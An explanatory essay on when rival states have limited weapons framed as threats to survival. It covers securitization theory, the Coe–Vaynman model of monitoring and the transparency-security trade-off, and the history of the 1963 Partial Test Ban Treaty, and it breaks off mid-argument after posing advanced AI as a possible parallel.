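# When weapons treated as threats to survival came under arms control, and whether advanced AI meets the same conditions

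## What does it mean for a weapon to be securitized and then restrained?

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit the weapons they test, build, hold or use. Its best-known examples come from the Cold War, the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to about 1990. Each government told its citizens that the other's weapons could end the nation's existence, and each built more of its own in reply. Yet in 1963 the two agreed to stop exploding nuclear devices in the atmosphere. In 1972 they agreed to give up biological weapons and nearly all defenses against long-range missiles. In 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. In 1993 the United States and Russia, which had succeeded the Soviet Union, agreed to destroy their chemical weapons.

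There are four common explanations for why these weapons came under arms control and others did not: they were of little military use, each side could check on the other, a shared scare had shaken both sides, or the technical race had reached a dead end. The question has come back because some developers of advanced AI now describe it as a threat to survival too. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable successors their developers are trying to build.

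### How a weapon becomes a matter of survival

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver proposed treating "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. A minister who calls a development a security problem is claiming a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Wæver called this securitization.

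Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full theory in *Security* (1998). Baele and Thomson describe the sequence in *Securitization Theory*. A securitizing actor tells an audience that a danger threatens the survival of a referent object, which is whatever the actor says must be protected, and that only urgent and extraordinary measures will save it. The actor is often a head of government but can also be a bureaucracy, a lobby or a pressure group. The claim alone is a "securitizing move". It succeeds if the audience accepts both the description of the threat and the measures.

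The hydrogen bomb is an example of a securitized weapon. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would work on a far more powerful weapon. The speakers were Truman and the officials, legislators and physicists who had pressed for the program. The referent object was the United States, and the danger was that the Soviet Union might get the new bomb first. The audience was Congress, which had to fund the program, and ultimately the public. The measures were a crash program and secrecy rules stricter than those for any other technology.

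In this story, Soviet bombs are the danger and American bombs are the remedy. If the audience accepts this account, the natural result is more weapons.

The theory is vague about how to tell whether a securitization has succeeded. Dalaqua (2011), in *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, a thesis on the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, finds more than one standard in the 1998 book. One passage requires the audience to accept the claim and the state to adopt exceptional measures, while another requires only permission to break the normal rules. The audience's role is also unsettled. Wæver wrote in 1995 that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", which gives the audience little role, but in the 1998 book the speaker and audience negotiate whether something is a security problem.

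Thierry Balzacq, one of the theory's main revisers, objected that its founders gave words too much power. As Dalaqua reports the point, nothing anyone says about a typhoon changes the typhoon. The objection clearly applies to weapons, since a warhead's yield doesn't depend on speeches. But speeches can affect whose survival people think is at stake and what they will put up with to protect it. A usable definition of securitization is limited to these effects. Securitization has happened when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and the people whose consent matters accept this, so that exceptional measures seem justified.

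*Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) describes securitizations so well established in institutions that they no longer need an explicit defense. The superpowers' nuclear forces soon fitted that description, with their own commands, laboratories and yearly budgets. A search for alarmed speeches in a given year could easily miss this kind of securitization.

### When the thing in danger is humanity

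Most early work on securitization dealt with states because, as Buzan and Wæver explained in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), states and similar groups readily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole world has trouble finding an audience. They called it macrosecuritization when something larger than a state must survive, which is humanity in the cases that matter for arms control. In national securitization, the ordinary kind, the nation must survive and a rival is the danger.

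Both kinds of argument were made about the hydrogen bomb. Three months before Truman's announcement, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer had advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program. Most of its members argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They saw the bomb itself as the threat, whoever owned it, and wanted it left unbuilt. Truman was the audience they needed to persuade, and he decided against their advice.

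People continued to make the argument after that defeat. Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, interprets the resettings of the Doomsday Clock as moves of this kind. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the clock since 1947 to symbolize how close the world is to catastrophe. Dalaqua, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, judges that the wider anti-nuclear campaign had mixed results. Governments came to treat the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries as a common danger, though the superpowers also had a selfish interest in limiting the number of nuclear states. The campaign failed to persuade governments to abolish the weapons. The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose dissertation abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, argued that great powers fail to act on threats to everyone when they come to see them mainly as threats to their own nations.

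### Arms control and the kinds of restraint

An issue can also be desecuritized, meaning that it moves out of emergency mode and into ordinary political bargaining. Wæver developed this idea while thinking about détente, the easing of relations between the two Cold War blocs. At the time, he thought the East-West conflict could only be managed, and that neither side would change much unless it felt sure the other accepted its existence. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* calls this pattern "change through stabilisation", in which an issue is no longer described as an emergency but the larger conflict still looms and may make it one again.

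The most generally accepted definition of arms control, according to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, comes from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. In 1961, they defined it as all military cooperation between potential enemies that serves to make war less likely, less extensive and violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. This doesn't require friendship or, strictly, any reduction in weapons. Because the definition is based on purpose, a measure to prevent accidental war counts even if both arsenals keep growing.

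The definition is broad enough that Vaynman counts the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany. The five agreements here belong to a narrower, rarer group, and they are more puzzling because neither superpower had defeated the other and either could have refused.

Restraint, in the sense that matters here, is an agreed limit on a weapon that states keep to for years, so a signature is only the start of it. The limit can fall at different points in a weapon's life:

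- A ban on use leaves the stockpile alone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited chemical and bacteriological warfare, but many governments reserved the right to answer in kind, which meant keeping something to answer with.
- A ban on possession requires states to destroy what they have and make no more.
- A ban on testing leaves existing weapons in place and makes it harder to develop or trust new designs.
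- A limit on numbers accepts the weapon and caps how many each side may deploy.

Real treaties combine these forms of restraint. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans both use and possession, and the 1987 missile treaty set a numerical limit of zero for one class of missile but did not limit similar missiles.

In the table, "national technical means" are the satellites, seismometers and other sensors that a state uses to check on a rival without its help. "On-site inspection" means that foreign or international inspectors work inside the inspected state.

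| Agreement | Signed | Parties | What it limited | What stayed free | How parties checked | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom; over 100 others later; never France or China | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Underground tests; building and holding nuclear weapons | Their own national technical means; no inspections | In force |
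| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Defenses against long-range missiles: two sites each, one each after a 1974 protocol, with at most 100 interceptors per site | Multiple warheads on missiles; a companion agreement froze only the number of offensive launchers | National technical means, with a ban on interfering with them | Ended in 2002, after US withdrawal |
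| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Over 180 states | Developing, making and holding biological and toxin weapons | Vaccines, defensive research and other peaceful work | No inspections; consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | United States, Soviet Union, later its successor states | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | Missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft; the nuclear warheads | Data exchange, on-site inspection, national technical means | Ended in 2019, after US withdrawal |
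| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Over 190 states | Developing, making, holding and using chemical weapons | Toxic chemicals for industry, medicine, research and protection | Declarations and on-site inspection by an international body | In force |

As the column of things left free shows, no agreement in the table touched the core of either superpower's nuclear arsenal, its long-range missiles and their warheads. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that admirers of the INF Treaty praise it for eliminating an entire category of weapons, though it covered only two countries and only their land-based missiles within a band of ranges. States may describe as restraint what is only a limit on weapons they can spare.

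The two treaties that have ended still count as cases, because the aim is to explain why rivals accepted each limit and kept it in place for about three decades.

### Four conditions that could turn out false

A state may give up a valuable weapon because its rival loses more, so a treaty doesn't show that the weapon was worth little. *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three aims that negotiators pursue, often at once: disarmament, stability (curbing weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage over the other side. Between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain used naval arms control to hold Japan to six-tenths of their own strength. Inferring a weapon's low value from the treaty itself would work for any treaty, so it can't explain why states restrained some weapons and not others. Each proposed condition therefore needs evidence from before the agreement,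 and some possible finding that would count against it.

A weapon has **low military utility** if it adds little to a state's power beyond what its other weapons already provide. This condition is met if, before the agreement, officials judged that they would lose little by accepting the limit. Staff studies, war plans, deployment schedules and budget requests can show this. The condition is not met if the armed forces were still asking for the weapon in quantity, or if leaders expected it to do a job that nothing else could. Testimony from after the signing is weak evidence, since officials who want a treaty ratified have good reason to understate what the state gives up. The judgment must also be about what the agreement limited. For the 1963 test ban, that means how much open-air tests offered that underground tests did not, rather than the value of nuclear weapons in general.

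**Verification** as a condition means that each side expected to detect any violation large enough to matter, in time to respond. The treaty text is not a reliable guide to this, because compliance may be easy to check from outside without an inspection clause, while inspectors may miss a hidden laboratory even under a treaty with many such clauses. Vaynman notes that more intrusive monitoring makes detection more likely and faster but can also expose a state's own vulnerabilities, so both sides must be able to check compliance with a level of exposure they will accept. The condition was absent if a government signed despite its experts' warning that cheating could go undetected.

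**Shared trauma** is a harm or near-disaster that leaders and publics on both sides know about and fear will recur. It must come before the decisive concessions, and leaders must have it in mind when they make them. An accident that one government concealed doesn't qualify, and neither does a crisis that broke out after the terms were settled. Fear can just as easily lead states to arm, as it did in Washington after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, so it isn't enough to show that people were frightened. They must have feared the weapon or the prospect of war, and not only the enemy.

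**Technological stalemate** exists when neither side expects further building to bring a lasting advantage. It is easy to confuse with low utility, but either can exist without the other. A government may regard its nuclear missiles as indispensable and still believe that another thousand would change nothing, because the rival would match them. Conversely, a weapon may be of little use now while one side's scientists expect a breakthrough soon. The condition fails if either government thinks it is about to pull ahead, even if it later proves mistaken.

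A condition that held in all five cases would still explain little if it also held for weapons that were never limited. These four conditions are also not the only possible explanations. Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval in a rival state makes its intentions harder to read, which can make a monitored agreement worth the risk.

Historians also have few documents from the Soviet side, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes. This matters because three of the four conditions depend on what both governments believed. American doubts about a weapon may survive in memos and minutes, but historians often have to infer Soviet views from what Moscow built and what it offered in negotiations.

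## Why do rivals so rarely limit arms that cost them both?

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the earliest one she could identify. That is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states, even counting terms that victors imposed on the defeated. Governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, or 2.5 percent of world output, according to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm. Spending had risen for eleven years in a row. New START, the treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The US president declined to extend it and promised a better treaty (Albertson 2026, *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*).

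Much of what rivals spend on arms cancels out. If two rivals each build a hundred missiles, both are poorer and neither is clearly stronger, so they could have agreed to build none and kept the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare this to the old puzzle of why states fight wars, which also destroy wealth to reach settlements that the parties could in principle have negotiated. They find arming even more puzzling because war, unlike arming, is rare.

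Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete. On that explanation, each side suspects that the other would sign, build in secret and then exploit the advantage. But a state that means to comply can prove it by letting its rival inspect, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. Fear of cheating therefore doesn't explain why governments refuse inspections that would settle the matter.

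### One state arms and the other watches

Coe and Vaynman address this question with a mathematical model of two states. The arming state might build a new weapon, and the monitoring state worries that it will. (They get similar results when both can arm.) The two states dispute something, such as territory or influence, and in each period the monitoring state proposes how to divide it. If the arming state accepts, it then decides whether to invest in the weapon. The investment is expensive and may fail. If it succeeds, the arming state is permanently stronger and the monitoring state has to offer it more.

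The monitoring state can also stop bargaining and make sacrifices to preserve its relative power, for example by invading, launching air strikes, imposing sanctions or building up its own military. These actions are equivalent in the model because they all involve that trade-off.

Without a deal, the arming state invests whenever it can. Coe and Vaynman assume this because otherwise there would be nothing to control. The arming state also keeps inspectors out. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that it does so because what inspectors learned could help its rival in a fight, not to hide the weapons program, which both sides already know about. The monitoring state then either tolerates the build-up or takes the costly action.

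Under an arms control deal, the arming state agrees not to invest in arms and the monitoring state gives it better terms in the underlying dispute. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, the better terms end and the two go back to arming or fighting. In a closed deal, the monitoring state relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. In an open deal, the arming state also admits inspectors, permits overflights or hands over information.

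### How good does detection have to be?

A closed deal works if the arming state expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one.
- λ is the chance that one period of investment produces the weapon.
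- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that hasn't yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, or what the two sides together gain from having a deal instead of arming or fighting.
- k is the cost of one period of investment.
- G is how much better off the arming state is with the new weapon than under punishment for cheating.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain minus the cost of the investment. The left side is the expected loss. The square brackets give the chance that the monitoring state learns of the cheating, either because the weapon works (the model assumes everyone would then know about it) or because it detects the attempt. S appears because it is the largest reward the monitoring state could offer before it would do better without a deal.

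Coe and Vaynman don't assign values to the symbols, but made-up numbers can illustrate the condition. Let the disputed stakes be worth 1 in each period. If δ is 0.9, the whole future is worth 10. Let k be 0.1 and S be 2, so that a deal saves the two sides a fifth of everything at stake. For a fairly slow weapon of moderate value, let λ be 0.2 and G be 4.5. The temptation is then −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.5, or 0.71. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 2, or 0.36 + 1.44τ. The loss is at least as large as the temptation when τ is about 0.24 or higher, so the deal would hold even if the monitoring state missed about three out of four failed attempts.

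| Weapon | λ | G | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, moderate value | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.24 |
| Slow, more decisive | 0.2 | 7.5 | 0.62 |
| Twice as fast, moderate value | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.74 |
| Twice as fast, more decisive | 0.4 | 7.5 | More than 1, so impossible |

A weapon needs much closer monitoring if it could decide a war or if a state could finish developing it quickly. Coe and Vaynman apply this to nuclear weapons. A country with advanced nuclear technology is harder to hold to a ban, because a secret program is more likely to succeed quickly. A limit of a hundred warheads is easier to monitor than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much less to a state that already has a hundred.

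In the model, the four proposed conditions for restraint also appear to partly substitute for one another. If a weapon has low military utility or the technical race has reached a stalemate, a successful cheater gains little, so G is small and mediocre monitoring may be enough. Shared trauma is not a variable in the model, but a scare that convinced both governments that an arms race could end in disaster would plausibly raise S. For the fast weapon of moderate value, raising S alone from 2 to 3 cuts the detection needed from 0.74 to 0.27. If this is right, we should not expect every successful case to meet all four conditions.

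### When inspection is dangerous

If a state's own intelligence can't detect cheating well enough, inspectors can provide the additional monitoring needed. Coe and Vaynman's second corollary is that a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military use, however great the temptation to cheat. Even if the weapon were decisive and the monitoring state slow to respond, good enough monitoring would leave that state no worse prepared than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

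This result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that one period of cheating is unlikely to produce the weapon before the monitoring state can react. The assumption does not hold in the last row of the table, where even certain detection would fail to deter cheating because the cheater is too likely to finish first. The assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but it would fail for a weapon that a state could complete between inspections.

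Inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also sees its defenses, its layout and perhaps the poor condition of the permitted weapons. That information makes an attack or an arms race more attractive to the monitoring state, which can't credibly promise to ignore what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating but not so revealing that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both requirements, a deal with inspections is impossible.

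How severe the trade-off is depends on the weapon and the state. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for a nuclear bomb with a ban on assembling the bomb. Production is slow, hard to disguise and done in a few large plants. Assembly is quick, could happen on many military bases and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to far more secrets. They would also learn more of value in a closed society with army-run factories than in a country where private firms own the sites and newspapers already report much of what inspectors would see.

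Governments recognized the problem early. In a 1951 report on disarmament proposals, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US." A Soviet proposal at the United Nations in 1959 made a similar point.

A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the trade-off, provided both sides trusted it. Iraq did not trust the inspectors the United Nations sent after the 1991 Gulf War to confirm that it had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. The United States had little hope of confirming this from outside, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore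 needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and the offices of the security service that both hid the weapons programs and protected Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved these sites. Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded and found no active programs.

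Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them and there would have been no war. This may be too confident. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that revealing more about past weapons work made it unlikely that sanctions would end, but so did continuing to deny it. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling the subordinates who carried out their policy. In the model's terms, the monitoring state wasn't offering a believable reward for compliance. If so, safer inspections might not have produced a deal. The two explanations are compatible, but only the danger inspections posed to the regime explains why Iraq was so protective of the palaces and the security service.

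Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the interwar years, when the great powers limited warships but not armies or aircraft, and in the Cold War, including the two rounds of talks that led to the INF Treaty. The arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of military spending over the past two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

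### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Inspection is harder when a weapon resembles a civilian technology. Almost all technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that this doesn't by itself prevent arms control, since every modern agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use. They think the outcome depends on how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. A monitoring state needs more information to detect cheating when the two versions look alike, and collecting that information exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated.

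Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, including early firearms and cyber weapons. Some changed character over time, which gave them 29 episodes to compare.

| Military and civilian versions | Use in armed forces and economy | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Agreements with several kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships | Agreements that spies could check |
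| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Plants that make nuclear material | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants show why the two properties need separate treatment. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so satellite photographs can't establish what it is for. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's military and industry, so inspectors learn little from them about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, while negotiating over the treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about exposing their military forces.

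Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row of the table a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons moved into this zone in the 1970s, when spacecraft became more maneuverable and armies and businesses came to rely on satellites. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers' talks in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 all failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that the ban cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could disclose too much.

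Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Coe and Vaynman about why the superpowers failed to freeze their long-range missiles in 1964 but limited them in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By about 1970 its missiles sat in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers. A US intelligence estimate from 1971 relied on these differences. Both explanations could be right, since sharper pictures and more distinctive rockets would each have made cheating easier to detect.

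The one notable exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed even though biotechnology falls inside the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe say the treaty still supports their theory because it had serious verification problems, but they had predicted that such problems would prevent an agreement altogether. Their theory deliberately leaves out other influences, such as how much governments value a weapon, and one of these may explain the treaty.

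### How much the weapon is worth

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. To judge desirability, a government weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which covers cruelty to soldiers, indiscriminate killing of civilians and danger to the political order. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but of the two, governments have banned only chemical weapons worldwide. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the unique political power that nuclear weapons give their owners, and conclude that arms control mostly succeeds with weapons that aren't especially valuable.

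Whether arms control is feasible depends partly on verification, but Lamberth and Scharre add several requirements that a model of two states in peacetime leaves out. The rule must be clear. Before the First World War, European states banned only projectiles that released poison gas, so Germany could claim to be within the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. States must also be able to comply, which is harder if a lost pilot can break the rule by accident. Finally, an agreement has a better chance if it needs fewer countries, and many Cold War agreements needed only two.

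In their view, states comply mainly because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind, and it matters little whether the agreement is legally binding. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a cheater loses the benefits of the deal.

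The two accounts differ on very valuable weapons. For Lamberth and Scharre, high military value can rule out a deal before anyone discusses inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, high value means a deal requires better monitoring, but states can still reach one if inspections don't reveal too much else. Comparing chemical and nuclear weapons doesn't settle the disagreement, because Coe and Vaynman would also expect nuclear abolition to fail. A few hidden bombs would be decisive, so abolition would require extraordinarily good monitoring, and they would expect numerical limits to fare better. A better test would be a weapon that armed forces valued highly but that a rival could inspect without learning much else. Coe and Vaynman would expect a deal in that case, while Lamberth and Scharre would expect resistance.

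### Why agreements come when they do

Arms control negotiations can fail and then succeed within a few years, while a weapon's physical properties often change slowly. Vaynman looks to domestic politics to explain why negotiations shift so quickly. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests may change a country's foreign policy. Foreign governments usually can't tell in advance whether the change will be for the better, so they become less sure of their old judgments about that country. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty, which political scientists usually associate with conflict, can lead to arms control in two ways.

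States that expect a rival to show restraint may manage without a written agreement. If political upheaval makes the rival less predictable, they can hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expect a rival to cheat usually refuse any deal. If they see a 90 percent chance that the rival has strong incentives to cheat, and a change of leadership lowers that to nearer 50 percent, a deal may become worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring in case their earlier judgment was correct. Vaynman places the INF Treaty in this second group.

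In her 2014 dissertation, Vaynman tested the idea on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, even after she accounted for other influences. How much monitoring an agreement included depended on how the states had regarded each other beforehand.

Vaynman's theory gives domestic politics a larger role than her work with Coe does. She and Coe argued that domestic quarrels over arms control are so bitter only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe, which leads each side to refuse the monitoring that the other side's hawks demand. They also assumed that each state knows the other's costs and potential gains, so their model has no room for doubts about a new leader. Vaynman's theory adds those doubts, but it can't explain agreements by itself, because leaders change and crowds protest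 much more often than rivals sign arms control agreements.

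## Did fear of fallout produce the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests?

People often credit the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a protest movement. In this account, nuclear tests spread radioactive dust, or fallout, around the world, scientists found it in children's teeth, and public alarm forced governments to stop the tests. *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), published in *The Appendix*, credits a survey of baby teeth in St. Louis with persuading President John F. Kennedy to sign the treaty.

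The dates make it harder to credit the ban to fear of fallout. Fallout became a public fear in 1954, but the United States and Britain first offered a ban limited to atmospheric and underwater tests in April 1959. The Soviet Union refused a partial ban three times before accepting one in July 1963. Anyone who credits fallout has to explain why the ban took nine years and why the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, changed his answer when he did.

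### From the Lucky Dragon to baby teeth

On 28 February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A military analysis from that May, reproduced in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), found that such a bomb contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to one man's death.

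The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, though its own studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Nuclear explosions produce this radioactive isotope, which behaves chemically like calcium. The Committee for Nuclear Information in St. Louis ran a survey of baby teeth, and its booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* traced strontium-90 from soil to grass to cows, and then through milk into children's bones and teeth. Strontium-90 in the city's milk rose from almost nothing before 1950 to a monthly peak of 38 picocuries per gram of calcium in June 1963.

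More than 300,000 children sent in teeth, according to Medical Xpress (2009), and the teeth of children born in 1964 contained about 50 times as much strontium-90 as those of children born in 1950. Kennedy died before the 1964 children were born, so that figure can't have influenced him, but earlier results could have, because by 1961 the scientists had shown that baby teeth gave an accurate record of strontium-90 in bone.

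Fallout made testing embarrassing for the United States. In May 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he saw a pause in testing as a way to put the Russians on the spot. In 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better warheads were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". But the embarrassment didn't slow testing, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958.

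### Why a full ban needed inspectors

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether a ban on all tests could be verified. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground ones down to five. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American testing for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. All three countries hurried through some last tests and stopped that autumn.

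Eisenhower also had a strategic reason to stop testing, since a ban would preserve an American lead. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had told him that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of 1958.

The moratorium lasted almost three years, but the negotiators couldn't turn it into a treaty. Winds carry debris from an open-air explosion across borders, but a small underground explosion may be detectable only as a tremor. In December 1958 the US Air Force reported, based on new data, that such tremors were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, added that a country could cheat by muffling an underground explosion. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but because its work was so secret, a review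 didn't find the mistake until several years later.

In the spring of 1960 the two sides came close to agreeing on a treaty that would have left small underground tests under a moratorium. Then on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the Paris summit that might have settled the remaining issues collapsed. The Soviets resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the Americans followed two weeks later. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion ever. Frank Barnaby, then director of SIPRI, put it at 58 megatons in a tenth-anniversary article accompanying Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty*. The superpowers carried out 244 tests in 1961 and 1962.

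The public still feared fallout, but that fear had little influence on either government once relations between them worsened and their armed forces pressed for new tests.

### Twenty inspections or three

American officials wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Their standard demand was 20 visits a year, which they based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about a hundred such tremors a year, so the three visits Khrushchev offered would have covered about 3 percent of them.

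The figures below come from TIME's chronology of the talks, Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) and, for April 1963, the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past).

| Date | US demand (inspections a year) | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
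| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years, or just over 4 a year | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a ban that exempted underground tests | None |

A misunderstanding made the last stage worse. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had said two to four visits would be enough, but the negotiator insisted he had mentioned only eight to ten. A Soviet official told Norman Cousins, an American editor acting as a go-between, that the leadership felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected three, according to the Office of the Historian's *295. Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*.

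By April 1963 the two sides were perhaps one or two inspections a year apart, which seems too small a gap to have prevented the treaty by itself. They had also failed to agree on how inspections would work, and Khrushchev disliked the whole idea. He wrote to Kennedy in January that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering it only to reach agreement. In his memoirs he also objected that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

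This is the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Kennedy assured Khrushchev that the United States wouldn't use inspections to gather other information. But the Soviet suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. In the United States, a treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where conservative Republicans insisted on an ironclad inspection system.

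Exempting underground tests removed the problem. Each side could detect the remaining explosions with its own instruments, which made the treaty a closed deal.

### Why Khrushchev accepted half a ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, both leaders wrote about disarmament. Kennedy wrote that perhaps they could make real progress "now, as we step back from danger," and he named a test ban as a priority (Office of the Historian, *239. Editorial Note*). In December Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis had made it possible to settle the "far simpler question" of testing, and he offered inspections again after a year of refusing them.

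Michael Wright, a British delegate at the Geneva talks, wrote in an article published with Delcoigne's in 1973 that the Soviet Union accepted a partial ban as "a sequel of Cuba" after its three refusals. The Cuban missile crisis fits the definition of shared trauma better than fallout does. Leaders and publics on both sides knew about it, it came before the decisive concession, and the danger stayed on Khrushchev's mind. When he opened the final talks in July 1963, he told the Western envoys that nuclear war would annihilate attacker and victim alike.

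But the Cuban missile crisis can't be the whole explanation either. Burr and Montford note that Khrushchev rejected a partial ban out of hand until late spring 1963, more than six months after the crisis. The crisis made him more willing to bargain over a full ban, but those talks broke down in January after ten meetings. Something else must have made a partial ban attractive.

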